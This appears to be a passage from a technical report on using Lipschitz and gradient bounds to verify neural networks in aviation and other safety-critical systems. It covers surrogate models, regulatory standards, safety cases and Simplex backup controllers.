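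The closest work on power grids is *Lipschitz-Guided Machine Learning Framework for Accelerating Transient Stability Analysis*, which presents the method for railway power supplies mentioned in the first section. The method relies on an estimated constant, so it does not give a proof. Nothing comparable seems to exist for a national grid. Size is one obstacle. A grid with 100 generators, each described by an angle and a speed, has 200 state variables, while the largest system with a Lyapunov proof in the previous sections had eight.

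### Networks that replace physical models

Aircraft manufacturers are studying surrogate networks, which are fast approximations of slow simulations or large tables. *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* is a tutorial on verifying one such network by abstract interpretation, a family of methods that run a program on sets of inputs at once.

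Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, describes two requirements for surrogates. One is local stability: if the inputs vary by up to 5%, every output $f_i$ must stay between a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$. The violation measure is

$$g(z)=\max_i\,\max\big(f_i(z)-u_i,\ l_i-f_i(z)\big),$$

and the property holds if $g$ is at most zero throughout the box. A verifier can apply the gradient bound to each term separately. The small boxes suit it well. With four inputs of size 1, the half-diagonal is 0.1, so $L_{\nabla f}=2$ adds a remainder of only 0.01.

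The other requirement is partial monotonicity, meaning that an output must never fall when a particular input rises. For example, the predicted braking distance should not shrink as the landing speed increases. This is a condition on a partial derivative, so extending a check at one point to the region around it requires $L_{\nabla f}$, as with the barrier condition. If the slope at a point is 0.1 and $L_{\nabla f}=2$, the slope cannot become negative within a distance of 0.05. Designers can also guarantee monotonicity by construction, for example by using activations that never decrease and keeping every weight between that input and the output non-negative, but this limits what the network can represent.

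Errors in the derivative matter when other software uses the surrogate's slope, for instance to optimise a flight path. As with the rippled barrier function, a network can match the physical model closely and still have the wrong slope. Suppose that the two differ by at most $e$ everywhere, and that the gradient of their difference has Lipschitz constant $M$. Comparing the difference at a distance $s$ on either side of a point shows that the slope error there is at most

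$$\frac{e}{s}+\frac{Ms}{2}.$$

Choosing $s=\sqrt{2e/M}$ limits the slope error to $\sqrt{2eM}$, provided the region extends that far on both sides. With $e=0.01$, the slope error is at most 0.1 if $M=0.5$, but could be as large as 1 if $M=50$. The constant $M$ is at most the sum of the gradient-Lipschitz constants of the network and the physical model, so the proof also needs a bound for the physical model.

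The most advanced industrial work uses methods related to Lipschitz bounds. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment manufacturer, applied formal methods to a network that estimates how long a component will remain usable. Cofer (2023) lists stability, robustness and monotonicity as the properties tested. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* presents this work as an investigation of how formal methods could support certification, not as approval of the network.

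In a talk hosted by MathWorks, Collins also presented a way to prove a surrogate's accuracy. The method splits the input space into regions and verifies that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each one. It is meant for networks with few inputs and a clearly bounded input range, which is also where gradient bounds work best. None of these descriptions mentions a gradient-Lipschitz bound, so they show that industry wants these properties but not that it uses such bounds to prove them.

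### What regulators and standards require

Several relevant aviation documents are in progress, and the international standard on neural network robustness is already in force. Besides EASA, the main bodies are SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, and ISO and IEC, which publish international standards.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Lipschitz or sensitivity bounds |
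|---|---|---|
| EASA's first proposed AI rules | Comments closed, final text pending | None named in public summaries |
| EASA's AI concept paper, Issue 3 | Draft | None named in public summaries |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 | None named in public summaries |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published in 2023 and current | Sensitivity thresholds that the user sets |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft | Covers statistical methods |

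In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA describes AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. The evidence includes robustness testing and a clear link to the aviation safety assessment. A Lipschitz certificate could contribute to this evidence, but the description does not require one. EASA earlier managed a two-year project to find concrete ways to show compliance, including for robustness.

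*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025 and closed the comment period in March 2026. By September it had not published its responses. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works alongside them, and a second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later.

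A neural network that flies an aircraft without human involvement therefore falls outside the first proposal. EASA began to address such systems in Issue 3 of its concept paper, which it released as a draft in June 2026 for ten weeks of comments. The draft adds reinforcement learning and "Level 3" AI, EASA's term for advanced automation. The cockpit system among the finalists in EASA's 2026 AI competition only helps crews compare options, and its developer says the pilot still makes the decisions.

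The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard for aircraft systems with machine learning is now due a year later than planned. EUROCAE had planned to publish it by the end of 2025. In August 2025, it invited comments on a draft (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), while SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target of June 2026. EUROCAE's current working group page, *WG-114*, gives 31 December 2026 and also lists a separate report on reinforcement learning, due in June 2027. Ducoffe connects the robustness of surrogates with this standard, but the public descriptions do not show whether the draft mentions Lipschitz constants.

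SAE and EUROCAE presented the draft to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) at a technical meeting in August 2025. The FAA does not appear to require a Lipschitz or sensitivity bound on neural networks.

The most specific document is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). It defines four properties that formal methods can check over a stated set of inputs:

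- **Stability:** the output stays the same, such as a classifier's choice of class.
- **Sensitivity:** the output varies by no more than a threshold.
- **Relevance:** the inputs have the expected order of importance.
- **Reachability:** a system controlled by the network avoids failure states or reaches goal states.

These definitions do not mention Lipschitz constants, but a bound on $L_f$ can prove a sensitivity claim. A gradient bound can also help prove a relevance claim if importance means the size of the partial derivative. Suppose the partial derivatives for two inputs are 0.5 and 0.2 at some point, and $L_{\nabla f}=2$. The difference between their sizes can shrink by at most $2\sqrt2$ per unit of distance, so the first input remains more important within 0.106 of that point.

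The standard provides a methodology, but users set the thresholds. It lists several verification methods, including Fast-Lip, which bounds the output's local Lipschitz constant for ReLU networks. It also states that most current neural networks are piecewise linear, which limits how widely gradient-Lipschitz bounds could be used as evidence under the standard.

### Where a certificate fits in a safety case

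A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers start with a broad claim, such as "this drone will not hit a building during a delivery", break it into smaller claims, and support each with evidence. A gradient-based certificate can support the claim that the controller satisfies a mathematical condition throughout a given region. The certificate's assumptions, such as the limits on model and sensor error, are separate claims that also need evidence.

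Proofs are attractive because testing alone cannot demonstrate very low failure rates. For large airliners, the usual target for catastrophic failures is below one per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure. A proof can rule out one cause of failure without that testing, but it does not rule out the others. If sensor error exceeds the limit assumed in the proof once every 100,000 hours, and each time could cause a crash, the proof cannot establish that the crash rate is below one per 100,000 hours.

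A certificate also applies to only one set of weights. If engineers retrain the network after an incident, they have to run the verifier again and keep records that tie each certificate to the version in use. EASA's description of AI assurance includes such configuration control. If the verifier returns "unknown" for the new version, the safety case no longer has a certificate to support its claim about the network.

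### Backup controllers

A simpler safeguard, called a Simplex architecture, lets the learned controller operate normally and switches to a verified backup when necessary. The designer proves that the backup can keep the system safe starting from any state in a certain set. Before each step, a monitor checks that the system will still be in this set at the next check, whatever the learned controller does in between.

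For example, suppose a car travels at 20 m/s, the backup controller brakes at 6 m/s², and the monitor checks the distance to the nearest stationary obstacle every 0.1 seconds. If the learned controller can accelerate at no more than 3 m/s², the car could travel another 2.0 metres and reach 20.3 m/s before the next check. Stopping from that speed takes 34.3 metres, so the monitor must switch to the backup if the obstacle is less than about 36.4 metres away. Braking immediately would take 33.3 metres, so the car starts braking only about three metres earlier than necessary.

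This proof depends on the distance sensor and the brakes, not on the network's gradient, Lipschitz constant or activations, so it remains valid after retraining as long as the acceleration limit holds. On ice, where the car might brake at only 1 m/s², stopping from 20.3 m/s would take 206 metres, and a monitor set for a dry road would switch far too late.

A backup controller also has to be able to bring the system to a safe state. A car can usually stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying until it can land. A classifier that fails to recognise a pedestrian may have no simpler substitute, although an independent distance sensor might still detect an obstacle. A cautious monitor can also switch to the backup so often that the learned controller brings little benefit.

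If no formula describes the states from which the backup can recover, a learned barrier function can be used instead. The barrier then needs a certificate, but the main controller does not. In continuous time, certifying the barrier again requires bounding its gradient over whole regions. This arrangement suits current verifiers because the barrier can be a small, smooth network with a few state variables as inputs, even when the controller is a large ReLU network that processes camera images.
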